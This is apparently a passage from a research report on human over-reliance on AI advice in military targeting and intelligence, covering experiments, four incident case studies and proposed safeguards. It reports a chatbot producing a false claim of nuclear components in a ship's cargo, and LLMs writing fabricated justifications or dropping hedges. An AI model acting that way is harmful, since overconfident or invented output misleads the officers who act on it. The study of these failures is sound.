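Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested a less direct form of help in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They had 81 officer cadets play a gunner protecting a patrol with a remotely controlled weapon. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, divided into two series. In one, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Cadets could shoot by clicking a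 mouse, but their orders allowed this only after they had positively identified hostile intent.

Some clips had labels like those object-recognition software adds, and some labels were wrong. Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels had a statistically significant effect on how often cadets decided correctly.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that cadets preferred to trust their own eyes and may have discounted the labels after being warned that the labels could be wrong. The warning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Skitka's students received a similar one and still followed most of their computer's wrong recommendations. However, the students had several instruments to monitor, while the gunner had a single scene to watch. The Australian labels also named only what was in the picture and left the cadet to decide what to do.

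Cadets made many mistakes in the cabin clips that the labels could have helped them avoid. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logit model, cadets viewing the clearer version decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the person carried a camera. They would therefore have shot about seven in ten of the people with cameras, and correct labels did not measurably reduce these mistakes. In the clearer version of the other series, cadets were right about 95% of the time, which left little to improve.

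The study had only 81 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect and is weak evidence that labels make no difference. In the clearer cabin clips, the 95% confidence interval for correct labels runs from about a third lower odds of a right decision to about a half higher, compared with the average across all label conditions.

### Why the results differ

| | Aircraft test | *Black Box Warfare* | Australian video test |
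|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9,000 adults; later 236 US cadets | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | 81 officer cadets |
| Decision | Is the aircraft friendly or hostile? | Approve a strike? | Shoot the person? |
| Stakes in the scenario | Misidentifying an aircraft | Civilian harm, high in some cases | Killing a civilian or failing to protect the patrol |
| Adviser | One sentence from an "AI algorithm" or "human analyst" | Replica of a targeting system, compared with human officers | Labels on a video |
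| Time | 10 or 7 seconds | Not given in the abstract | About 20 seconds |
| Wrong advice | At random | Not given in the abstract | Wrong labels in a third of the scenarios |
| Main measure | Changing an answer; following wrong advice | Difference in approval between human and machine sources | Correct decisions |

The aircraft test may understate reliance because people had to answer before they saw the advice. The software then reminded them of their first answer, which gave them a position to defend. A watch officer who asks an LLM which aircraft can fly usually hasn't formed an answer yet.

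The stakes probably also affect how much people defer to a machine, but it is not obvious in which direction. Dobos and colleagues describe the theory of moral buffering, which holds that people defer to a machine to share the blame if something goes wrong. This theory predicts the most deference when civilians may die, but the Israeli results suggest the opposite. Perhaps officers feel more exposed if they approve a strike on a machine's recommendation than on a colleague's, because a colleague can share the responsibility.

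An officer who doubts a proposed strike can usually withhold approval, which may lose the chance to hit the target but avoids killing anyone by mistake. He has no similarly safe option with a missile warning, because ignoring a correct alarm can lead to deaths. Reluctance to approve proposed strikes is therefore weak evidence of how the same officer would treat an alert, and even weaker evidence of how he would treat a routine list of spare parts.

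These experiments also leave out conditions that are likely to produce over-reliance. Parasuraman and Manzey attributed it largely to divided attention, but none of the tests gave participants a second task to do at the same time. Wrong advice was also common in the aircraft test. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when an aid was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

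The experiments also did not measure omission errors. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure them, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. In the other two experiments, participants were already looking at the strike or the person they had to judge. Nobody had to notice an event that the system had failed to report, so the results don't show how well staff would catch such events.

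The findings are therefore compatible. For example, an officer could question a proposed strike near a school and, on the same shift, accept a fuel report without reading it.

### When less aversion makes decisions worse

*Black Box Warfare* presents the drop in aversion after explanations as an improvement because participants evaluated recommendations more thoughtfully. But whether decisions improve depends on which extra strikes officers approve. Suppose a system proposes 100 strikes, of which 80 are valid, and explanations raise approvals from 68 to 74. Decisions would improve if the six extra strikes were valid, but worsen if they were not.

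| | No explanations | Explanations improve judgement | Explanations only increase trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid strikes approved | 60 | 70 | 62 |
| Invalid strikes approved | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total approved | 68 | 74 | 74 |

Aversion falls by the same amount whether the explanations improve participants' judgement or only increase their trust. But invalid strikes fall by half if judgement improves and rise by half if only trust increases. To tell which has happened, researchers have to include recommendations they know to be wrong and count how many of them the participants approve.

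An officer can check a recommendation if he is given a dated list of the reports behind it. A fluent paragraph written by an LLM may persuade him without helping him check the recommendation, and the explanations from Shaw and Nave's chatbot may have had this effect when the chatbot was wrong.

Aversion to AI recommendations does not necessarily limit the number of strikes, because AI can generate far more targets than people can. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 90% of the human targets but only 45% of the machine's, they would approve 90 a year from people and about 8,200 from the machine. Other limits, such as the supply of weapons, would restrict strikes long before they reached that number.

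Shereshevsky worries that this could greatly increase destruction even if every target is lawful. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every lawful target. He presents this as a theoretical argument that still needs testing.

### Experienced staff on a long shift

None of these studies tested experienced headquarters staff using an LLM through a long shift. The American and Australian participants were cadets. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian clips lasted about four minutes in total. Many of the Israeli participants may have had operational experience, but they judged proposed strikes in a replica of a targeting system rather than questioning a language model while messages kept arriving.

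Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the military and officers in mid-career or later. Experience could reduce over-reliance or increase it. A battle captain who knows how long runway repairs take may reject an impossible answer at once, but one who has used the same tool successfully for a year may no longer check it.

A realistic test would also take a lot of trained officers' time. With 30 answers a shift and 1% of them wrong, as in the earlier example, researchers would need about 333 shifts to observe 100 wrong answers ($100/0.3$). If each shift lasted eight hours, that would be more than 2,600 hours.

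## Incidents: what case reports show

Incident reports cover conditions the experiments leave out, such as real weapons, tired crews and errors that nobody planted. In four cases from 1988 to 2026, a wrong claim was passed on several times before anyone checked it properly. People died in three of them. Only the latest case clearly involves an LLM.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew worked in the ship's combat information centre, a small operations centre, using Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft and displays data about them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. Its report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), compared the crew's testimony with the Aegis data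 tapes. According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily inside its air corridor and transmitted a civilian code.

The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used, so the crew initially labelled it "unidentified assumed hostile". About three minutes after take-off, an operator queried its transponder, the device that answers a radio signal with an identifying code. He received a military code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators could not confirm where it came from, but a military aircraft on the ground is a plausible source. The operator had aimed his query at the airfield, and it did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. Atmospheric conditions were also carrying signals unusually far that day. He announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label into the system. The military code never reappeared,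 but only one officer questioned the label, suggesting that the aircraft might be an airliner.

Shortly before Captain Will Rogers fired, another operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the operator's own display must have shown it climbing. The captain's adviser on air threats passed the report on without looking at the altitude reading on his own console. He told the inquiry that he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. Rogers was directing a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time, and the large screens he relied on could not show altitude. He gave the order to fire when the airliner was about nine nautical miles away and above 13,000 feet.

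Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and that decision. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide. But the adviser needed only a glance to check the altitude, so lack of time does not fully explain his mistake. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure what is happening reject or misread data that do not fit.

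The crew had some reason to expect a fighter. In the month before, US ships in the region had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet one of the region's control centres handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July. Ships rarely had cause to challenge airliners, so the challenges were a poor guide to how many airliners were in the air. The aircraft's failure to answer was also weak evidence that it was a fighter, because the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

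Senior officers disagreed about the importance of the altitude report. Crist thought it might have been pivotal and issued a letter of censure to the adviser. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have settled the matter, because an aircraft at that height could still have attacked within the next nine miles. The defence secretary ordered the letter withdrawn. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe said that Rogers thought he needed clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, and never received it. Under that standard, a commander would continue to treat an unidentified aircraft as a threat even if no further evidence against it arrived.

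The evidence is unusually good because the tapes do not depend on anyone's memory. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the first official account had the aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its corridor. Without the tapes, that account might well have stood. Three other members of the watch also believed that the aircraft was descending, although they may not have reached that conclusion independently. However, analysts could not extract data from the system that drove the large screens, and Fogarty had no access to the wreckage or the flight recorder. He also worked for Central Command, which was responsible for the operation.

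The crew trusted one another's reports over a correct display, so this was not over-reliance on a tool. An LLM that summarised voice and chat could repeat their mistake. It would have received "F-14, descending" from several experienced people and, without the radar data, might have presented their agreement as confirmation.

### Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down one American and one British aircraft, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Unlike the system on the Vincennes, the Patriot software misidentified the aircraft, classifying one as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In another incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked a US fighter, whose pilot took it for an enemy battery and bombed its radar.

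The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the incidents and published a short summary of its classified report. It found weaknesses at each stage between the radar and the decision to fire. The transponder system that should have identified friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Connections to other radars and headquarters were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The batteries operated largely automatically, and their crews had learned to trust the software.

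That arrangement suited a heavy missile attack, in which people cannot check every target. But in 30 days of fighting, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns were one for every 20,500 sorties. If the nine missiles and two aircraft were the only targets the batteries fired at, 18% of their targets were friendly ($2/11 \approx 0.18$). As with rare threats in an alerting system, a classifier can classify almost every aircraft correctly and still be wrong about a large share of those it flags.

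The same review judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles. The batteries destroyed eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none caused damage or deaths. If crews had stopped to question every classification, they might have prevented the shootdowns but also let a missile through.

SpaceNews summarised the review as finding that the Pentagon had given the Patriot too much autonomy. The Defense Science Board was more guarded about the causes, describing complex chains of failures and warning that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong. A crew that believes a ballistic missile is approaching has little time to check, but the Board's summary does not show how long these crews had or what they did in that time.

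This may therefore not have been over-reliance in the strict sense. The transponder system was failing and links to other radars were weak, so the crews may have had nothing to check the classification against. If so, telling them to be more sceptical would have helped little.

### The Minab school strike, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Estimates of the death toll differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts it at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV gives 168 in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children.

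The Los Angeles Times article is a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from unnamed officials, some of them directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. They described a series of small failures that began years before the war. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the US military had classified the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls and new entrances separated the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

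An American analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the main database the military uses to develop targets. The site's entry in that database still described a Revolutionary Guard facility and did not mention the changes. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, according to The Decoder, but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

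Old satellite images may have added to the problem. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, an earlier New York Times investigation found that targeting staff used images about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because an image from early 2019 should have shown the walls and the football pitch. The images may have been older than reported or too coarse to show these features, or staff may have seen the features and not recognised a school.

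Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise the targets. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence.

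Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, until Hegseth cut most of the teams. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. At ten minutes per target, that person would have needed about 167 hours, or roughly four 40-hour weeks, to review the 1,000 targets struck on the first day. Officials also said commanders had decided not to involve the group in planning. It is uncertain whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

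The officials said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why staff expected this. If the account is right, staff made an omission error by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn about a similar belief, that the system "already cross-checks everything".

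Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter. This suggests that Maven did not do so reliably before, even if its users thought it did. The new function could have found the 2019 note only if someone had connected the tool that held it.

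Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on its own to attack the school. Any role an LLM played is conjecture. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if that is correct, it does not show that Claude processed the Minab record, which an ordinary database query for Revolutionary Guard naval sites would also have returned. Claude could also have made the error worse, such as by writing a convincing justification for the strike, but no published evidence shows that it did.

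The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, although a preliminary internal review concluded by early March that American forces were probably responsible. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a July CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the main investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon has not released it. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how much weight investigators gave to Maven, the database, the staff cuts or the compressed schedule. The unnamed officials may also have institutional reasons to stress some of these factors over others.

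United Nations investigators reached a legal conclusion in September without settling those questions. They judged that the United States had not taken every practicable step to check what it was about to hit, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that they found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another on the same day were war crimes. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said the command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, but added that targeting had declined as a career and that he could barely find people for such posts as early as 2017.

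### The Chinese cargo ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the Iran war, the US military prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because of a false intelligence report. CNN disclosed the episode on 18 September, citing four unnamed people. Schuler (2026) gives the fullest English summary in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

An analyst in US special operations forces asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepted communications and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Officers who received it began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to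 board and military aircraft were already in the air.

Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered that AI had helped produce the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

The published facts do not show what kind of mistake the chatbot made, though most of the coverage calls it a hallucination. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The chatbot may have invented the components, or it may have misread a real item with both civilian and nuclear uses, such as a specialised pump or valve. An analyst could have caught an invented item by searching the manifest, but a misreading would have been harder to catch because the item would have been listed and the analyst would have needed to know what it was for.

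Accounts also differ on where the analyst worked. Business Today and SC Media's *AI intelligence report falsely identifies weapons on Chinese ship* place the analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. Schuler refers only to a Special Operations Command analyst, while the Hindustan Times reports that the intelligence about the manifest came from the Pacific command. Some outlets may have assumed that the analyst worked where the intelligence originated. Business Today reports that commanders authorised the interception, whereas the other accounts describe only preparations for it.

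The other articles about the episode add little evidence because they all derive from CNN's story. CNN's four sources are better than one, but they may have learned of the episode from the same colleague or document. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered CNN's questions, and no official confirmation or inquiry has come to light since. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed what checks the report passed through or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot's reading was wrong. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

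If the account is accurate, it is the clearest of the four cases of over-reliance on a language model. Evidence that could have exposed the error was available, since the analyst had access to the intelligence about the manifest and the later check succeeded by going back to the underlying material. Several sources blamed the pressure for speed. Older intelligence officials said that AI had pressured analysts to produce and distribute reports faster, according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, which carried a longer version of CNN's account. Several sources also said that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough questioning, though this is a few people's impression and was not measured.

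### How a format hides where a claim came from

Readers of a standard intelligence report normally assume that a trained analyst weighed the sources and that the wording reflects their strength. The false report about the ship looked as if it had been prepared this way. The officers who received it apparently could not see what the analyst had asked the chatbot, or which statements came from the manifest and which the model had inferred. They learned that a chatbot was involved only when someone went back to the underlying intelligence.

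Suppose that 95% of the reports in a certain format have proved right, but a chatbot's unchecked readings of manifests are right only 70% of the time. An officer who receives these readings in the familiar format will expect 5% of them to be wrong, when 30% are. His trust in the format is reasonable, given its record. The mistake is to put unchecked claims into a format that readers associate with checked ones.

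The second use of AI did not independently check the findings. A model that has to put findings into a standard format will normally keep them, right or wrong, and improve the prose. It may also remove hedges, so that "this could indicate" in a chat answer becomes "the vessel is carrying" in the report, especially if the report has a field for conclusions but none for uncertainty. No published account shows whether this happened with the ship, but the analysts whom Banstola and colleagues observed did delete an assistant's statements of uncertainty.

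People can produce the same effect without AI. On the Vincennes, one momentary reading became "F-14" in the combat system, and Crist described that entry as a "positive, authoritative identification". People who later saw or heard the label had no indication that it rested on a single signal. At Minab, an assessment from years earlier had become an entry in the official database. Old entries can look the same as new ones unless the screen shows their date and source.

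An LLM adds to this problem because it can fill in a formal report in seconds. An analyst who writes the report by hand has to name the source for each statement, and he may notice a gap as he does so. He loses that opportunity when software writes the report. A polished report also becomes weaker evidence that anyone has spent time on the contents.

### Who could have checked, and how long they had

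| | Vincennes | Patriot | Minab | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claim | A fighter is descending towards the ship | A friendly aircraft is a missile | A school is a military facility | The cargo includes nuclear weapons components |
| Where it came from | The crew's reports | The system's classification | An old database entry | A chatbot's reading of intelligence |
| Who could have checked | The captain's adviser, on his own console | The crew, but with few independent sources | Database analysts, target reviewers and a civilian harm team | The analyst, or any recipient with access to the sources |
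| Time available | Under a minute for the captain's decision | Not published, probably short | Years for the database; less for the target list | Not published, but enough to launch aircraft |
| What made it look vetted | Trusted colleagues agreed | Crews had learned to trust the software | It was in the official database and Maven raised no warning | It had the format of a standard report |
| Evidence | Data tapes and testimony | Public summary of a classified review | Satellite images and unnamed officials | Unnamed sources of one news organisation |

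Time pressure only partly explains these incidents. In the laboratory, a deadline mainly reduced people's ability to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. That fits the Vincennes, where even a sceptical officer might not have identified the airliner in the time left. But analysts had about seven years after the 2019 note to correct the Minab entry, and somebody found time to check the report about the ship. The hours that software saves could be spent checking targets, but in the first days of the Iran war they seem to have been spent mostly on striking more of them.

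The Minab target also passed through a process that traditionally involves analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. In the laboratory, two-person crews did not measurably outperform people working alone, and adding more people also does little to prevent errors if they all rely on the same database entry.

The boarding was stopped because officials went back to the source material. The officer on the Vincennes only had to look at another part of his console. The Minab reviewers would have needed a recent picture or a note in a system they may not have known about. The Patriot crews may have had no better source. An instruction to "verify the output" would therefore have meant a different task in each case, and the Patriot crews might have been unable to follow it.

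### Errors and successes that nobody reports

News organisations rarely report that a chatbot read a manifest correctly, or that an analyst noticed its mistake and deleted the answer. The public record therefore leaves out most correct uses and most errors caught early, particularly in classified work.

Suppose analysts write 10,000 reports with AI and 200 contain a serious error. Colleagues catch 190 of these the same day, nine go unnoticed without doing harm, and one leads to aircraft taking off. The public hears about that one. The news story would be the same whether the same analysts would have made 400 serious errors without AI, in which case the tool halved the number, or 50, in which case it quadrupled it.

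Investigators also start from a disaster and work backwards, so every missed check looks like a cause. The adviser on the Vincennes accepted a colleague's report without looking at his own console, but officers probably do this many times a day without harm. Crowe argued that nobody can double-check every piece of data in battle. To judge how dangerous the habit is, investigators would need to know how often officers skip such a check and how often the unchecked report is wrong. Of the four cases, only the Patriot review gives even a rough denominator, 41,000 sorties.

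These cases also all involve people who believed something false, so they cannot show whether staff more often trust their tools too much or too little. A watch officer who dismisses a correct warning may contribute to a surprise attack or a missed target, and later accounts may describe this as an intelligence failure without mentioning the tool. An earlier failure to respond to a threat also influenced the Vincennes case. The frigate USS Stark did too little to defend itself when an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked it in 1987. US commanders in the Gulf then received new rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first, and the lessons from the Stark helped shape the decision of the Vincennes's captain, who fired too soon.

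The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, errors comparable to the one about the Chinese ship had happened before and the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes. The sources did not say how many errors had occurred or how many reports were written with AI, so it is not possible to calculate an error rate from their account.

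## Measures against over-reliance and the evidence for them

There are many proposals for catching AI mistakes but few tests of them, and most of those tests were on civilians doing short tasks. A useful measure leads staff to catch more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones, and the errors it prevents justify the time it takes.

### Links, uncertainty and explanations

A link beside each statement lets an officer open the record behind it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI advice, cites earlier work in which links and explanations reduced over-reliance, although few people inspected the evidence. Perhaps those few caught enough errors to improve the average, or some people doubted the answer because of a date in the link, without opening it. Unopened links may also reassure an officer who takes them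 as a sign that somebody has checked the statements.

If a tool gives an officer 30 answers a shift, each with three links that take 20 seconds to check, checking every link takes half an hour. With three minutes to spare, he can check the links for three answers. If he picks them at random, he sees the evidence for about a tenth of the tool's errors. He would use the time better by checking the three answers that somebody is about to act on, where errors matter most. Printing the source sentence and its time beside each statement would save him from opening links, but neither method would show him a message that the search missed.

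Tools can also show how uncertain an answer is. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), LLMs usually write in plain statements, which people read as confident. It proposes that developers improve how models express uncertainty, in words or as a score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes explanations of a verdict from explanations of the model's uncertainty about it. At the damaged air base, the first kind might read "nine aircraft can fly, because the database lists nine as undamaged". The second might read "uncertain, because every database entry predates the attack", which, unlike the first, shows the officer what he should check.

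The wording of a probability also matters. Probasco and colleagues compare "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. The second version lets an officer ask how many cases there were and whether the current situation resembles them. Ordinary software should do the counting, because an LLM can make up the record of past cases. Scores from other kinds of AI can also mislead, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers can report wrong labels with high confidence.

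A general warning, such as a banner stating that AI makes mistakes, is easy to add but probably does little. Skitka's students and the airline pilots all received warnings or reminders, and most still followed false advice. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A banner on all 1,000 does not show which 10, and staff soon stop reading it. Suppose instead that a warning appears only on the 50 answers whose sources conflict or predate a known event, and that six of the 10 errors are among them. Then 12% of the marked answers are wrong, and checking all 50 at two minutes each takes about three minutes a shift. But four errors remain among the 950 unmarked answers, and staff may assume that someone has checked those, as some at Central Command reportedly did before the Minab strike.

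Some studies found that explanations help people use AI advice more efficiently, while others found that certain types increase over-reliance. Probasco and colleagues point out that an LLM's fabricated justifications tend to match what the user expects rather than how the model reached its answer, and that they can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

The findings may differ because checking an explanation is easier than doing the task in some cases but not in others. An officer can check "aircraft 12 carries the wrong missile, see the 21:40 loading record" in seconds. To check "the eastern route offers the best balance of risk", he would have to repeat the analysis, so he is more likely to judge it by how well it reads. *Black Box Warfare* reports that aversion fell after explanations, but either kind of explanation could have caused this.

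### Judging first and arguing back

Another approach is to interrupt people before they accept an AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs they call cognitive forcing functions. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes one that makes people decide before they see the advice, one that slows the process down, and one that shows the advice only to people who ask for it. Deciding first is meant to counter anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

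These designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A headquarters that chooses its software by user satisfaction might therefore remove the most effective safeguard. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others, so the benefit may be smallest for those who most need help.

Buçinca and colleagues studied decisions, where a person can easily commit to an answer in advance. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* examines whether the method also works for text that an AI drafts. An officer can write "hold the mission" before he reads a recommendation, but drafting his own two-page summary before he reads the tool's would defeat the tool's purpose. He could instead write down the one fact that would change his decision, then look for it in the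 summary.

Committing first may also make people defend a wrong judgement against good advice. Suppose that a tool gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. An officer who catches 25% of its errors and rejects 3% of its right answers makes 102 mistakes, accepting 75 wrong answers and rejecting 27 right ones. If committing first raises the two rates to 40% and 5%, the officer makes 105 mistakes, accepting 60 wrong answers and rejecting 45 right ones. The total barely changes, but accepting fewer wrong answers and rejecting more right ones is much better for proposed strikes and worse for lists of spare parts. At a minute each, committing first on all 30 answers in a shift would take half an hour.

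A dissertation on AI in military cyber intelligence tested three ways of making people think harder about advice: adversarial questioning, in which they challenged the conclusion; alternative scenarios; and aids to reasoning about probability. Each of the 156 participants used one method or, in the control group, none. Adversarial questioning worked best, raising decision accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control group (Cohen's $d$ = 1.30). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who used it did better than about 90% of the control group. The benefit of adversarial questioning was largest when the intelligence was ambiguous.

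The effect is remarkably large, but it comes from one experiment in a dissertation, with about 39 people per method if the groups were equal. Overall accuracy also does not show how much of the gain came from rejecting wrong advice and how much from accepting right advice. The result is promising enough to repeat with watch officers, because the method needs no new software, only a few minutes for someone to ask what would have to be true for the answer to be wrong and then check whether it is.

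The same dissertation reports 50 exercises between attacking and defending teams. Analysts and AI together detected 71% of the attacks, analysts alone 46% and AI alone 39%. If analysts and AI had missed attacks independently, and a detection by either had counted, together they would have detected about 67% ($1 - 0.537 \times 0.615$). The combination therefore did about as well as two independent sources of warning would, unlike the average human-AI pairing in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

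### Training and planted errors

US Army instructors are developing an eight-hour, hands-on course for soldiers who operate Maven, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026). The Army trained its first instructors in the last week of February 2026, just before the Iran war began. The lead for the training plan said the system was reaching units so fast that the Army had to deliver training as quickly as possible. The Army's announcement describes the course as a way to help commanders make better-informed decisions faster, and does not mention teaching soldiers to recognise wrong output.

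CSET recommends that operators study the system's limits and that those involved in lethal operations take an examination for an official qualification. Their units would also need regular certification, because a team can fail even if each member has passed. Probasco and colleagues cite a programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as an early example of qualifying users, but give no results for it.

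The evidence for training in general is weak. Flawed advice still misled the doctors who had taken a course on LLMs, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that practice alone was not enough. The most encouraging result comes from Shaw and Nave, whose participants rejected about twice as much wrong advice when they were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback. The experiment combined the two, so the effect of feedback alone is unknown, but a headquarters could copy the feedback more easily than the payment.

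In ordinary service, officers seldom get such feedback because they do not learn about the errors they miss. Software could provide it by planting errors. It would occasionally give an officer a wrong answer, wait for the officer to accept or reject it, then reveal the error and restore the correct answer. Airport security services use a version of this method, in which software adds false images of weapons to X-rays of bags.

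Planted errors would also let a headquarters measure how often its staff catch errors. Planting two a shift would give 100 errors in 50 shifts, whereas 100 real errors would take 333 shifts to appear at an error rate of 1%. An officer who works 20 shifts a month would see 40 planted errors in that time. If he caught ten, his true detection rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 40%, which is too wide a range to judge him by. If a watch of 12 officers caught 120 of 480, the range would be 21% to 29%, narrow enough to show whether a new display or course has helped.

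But planting errors can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Two planted errors a shift raise the apparent error rate from 1% to about 7%, so officers may start to reject more correct answers, and the headquarters has to count those rejections too. Staff may also learn to spot only the kinds of error that designers think of. The greatest danger is that a planted error ends up in a real order. The software would have to withdraw each one before anyone else could see it, and no headquarters should plant errors in live proposals for strikes.

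### A second reader with the same summary

A colleague who reads only the same summary cannot find what it leaves out, so their review is not a fully independent check. Suppose that, of 100 wrong summaries, 60 contain a false statement that a careful reader could notice and 40 omit an important message. Suppose also that each reader notices half of the false statements, independently of the other readers.

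| Who checks | Wrong summaries caught |
|---|---|
| One reader of the summary | 30 |
| Two readers of the summary | 45 |
| Any number of readers of the summary | At most 60 |
| One reader of the summary and one of the original messages | 65 |

The last row assumes that a person who reads the original messages catches half of the errors of each kind. This takes longer than reading the summary, perhaps 20 minutes instead of two, so a headquarters can do it only for a few decisions. An extra reader of the summary needs less time, but that time is poorly spent if people think that two signatures mean two checks.

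### Designing the workflow

Several of these problems become smaller if the LLM does less. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give it a narrow role partly to keep hallucination to a minimum. A narrow task is also easier to test, and staff can learn where the tool tends to fail. However, it is less convenient for staff to move between several tools than to type everything into one window. The limit may also exclude tasks that a newer model handles well, in which case the headquarters can test that model and widen the limit.

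A commander can tighten or relax permission to use a tool as the situation changes, which Probasco and colleagues compare to adjusting a weapons posture. For example, a commander might let an LLM filter logistics chat but not air-defence reports, and suspend the filter if jamming starts, because the data would no longer resemble the test data. They also want each unit to have an AI safety officer, who would record errors and report them to developers and other users. These records would give a headquarters error counts, which public case reports lack.

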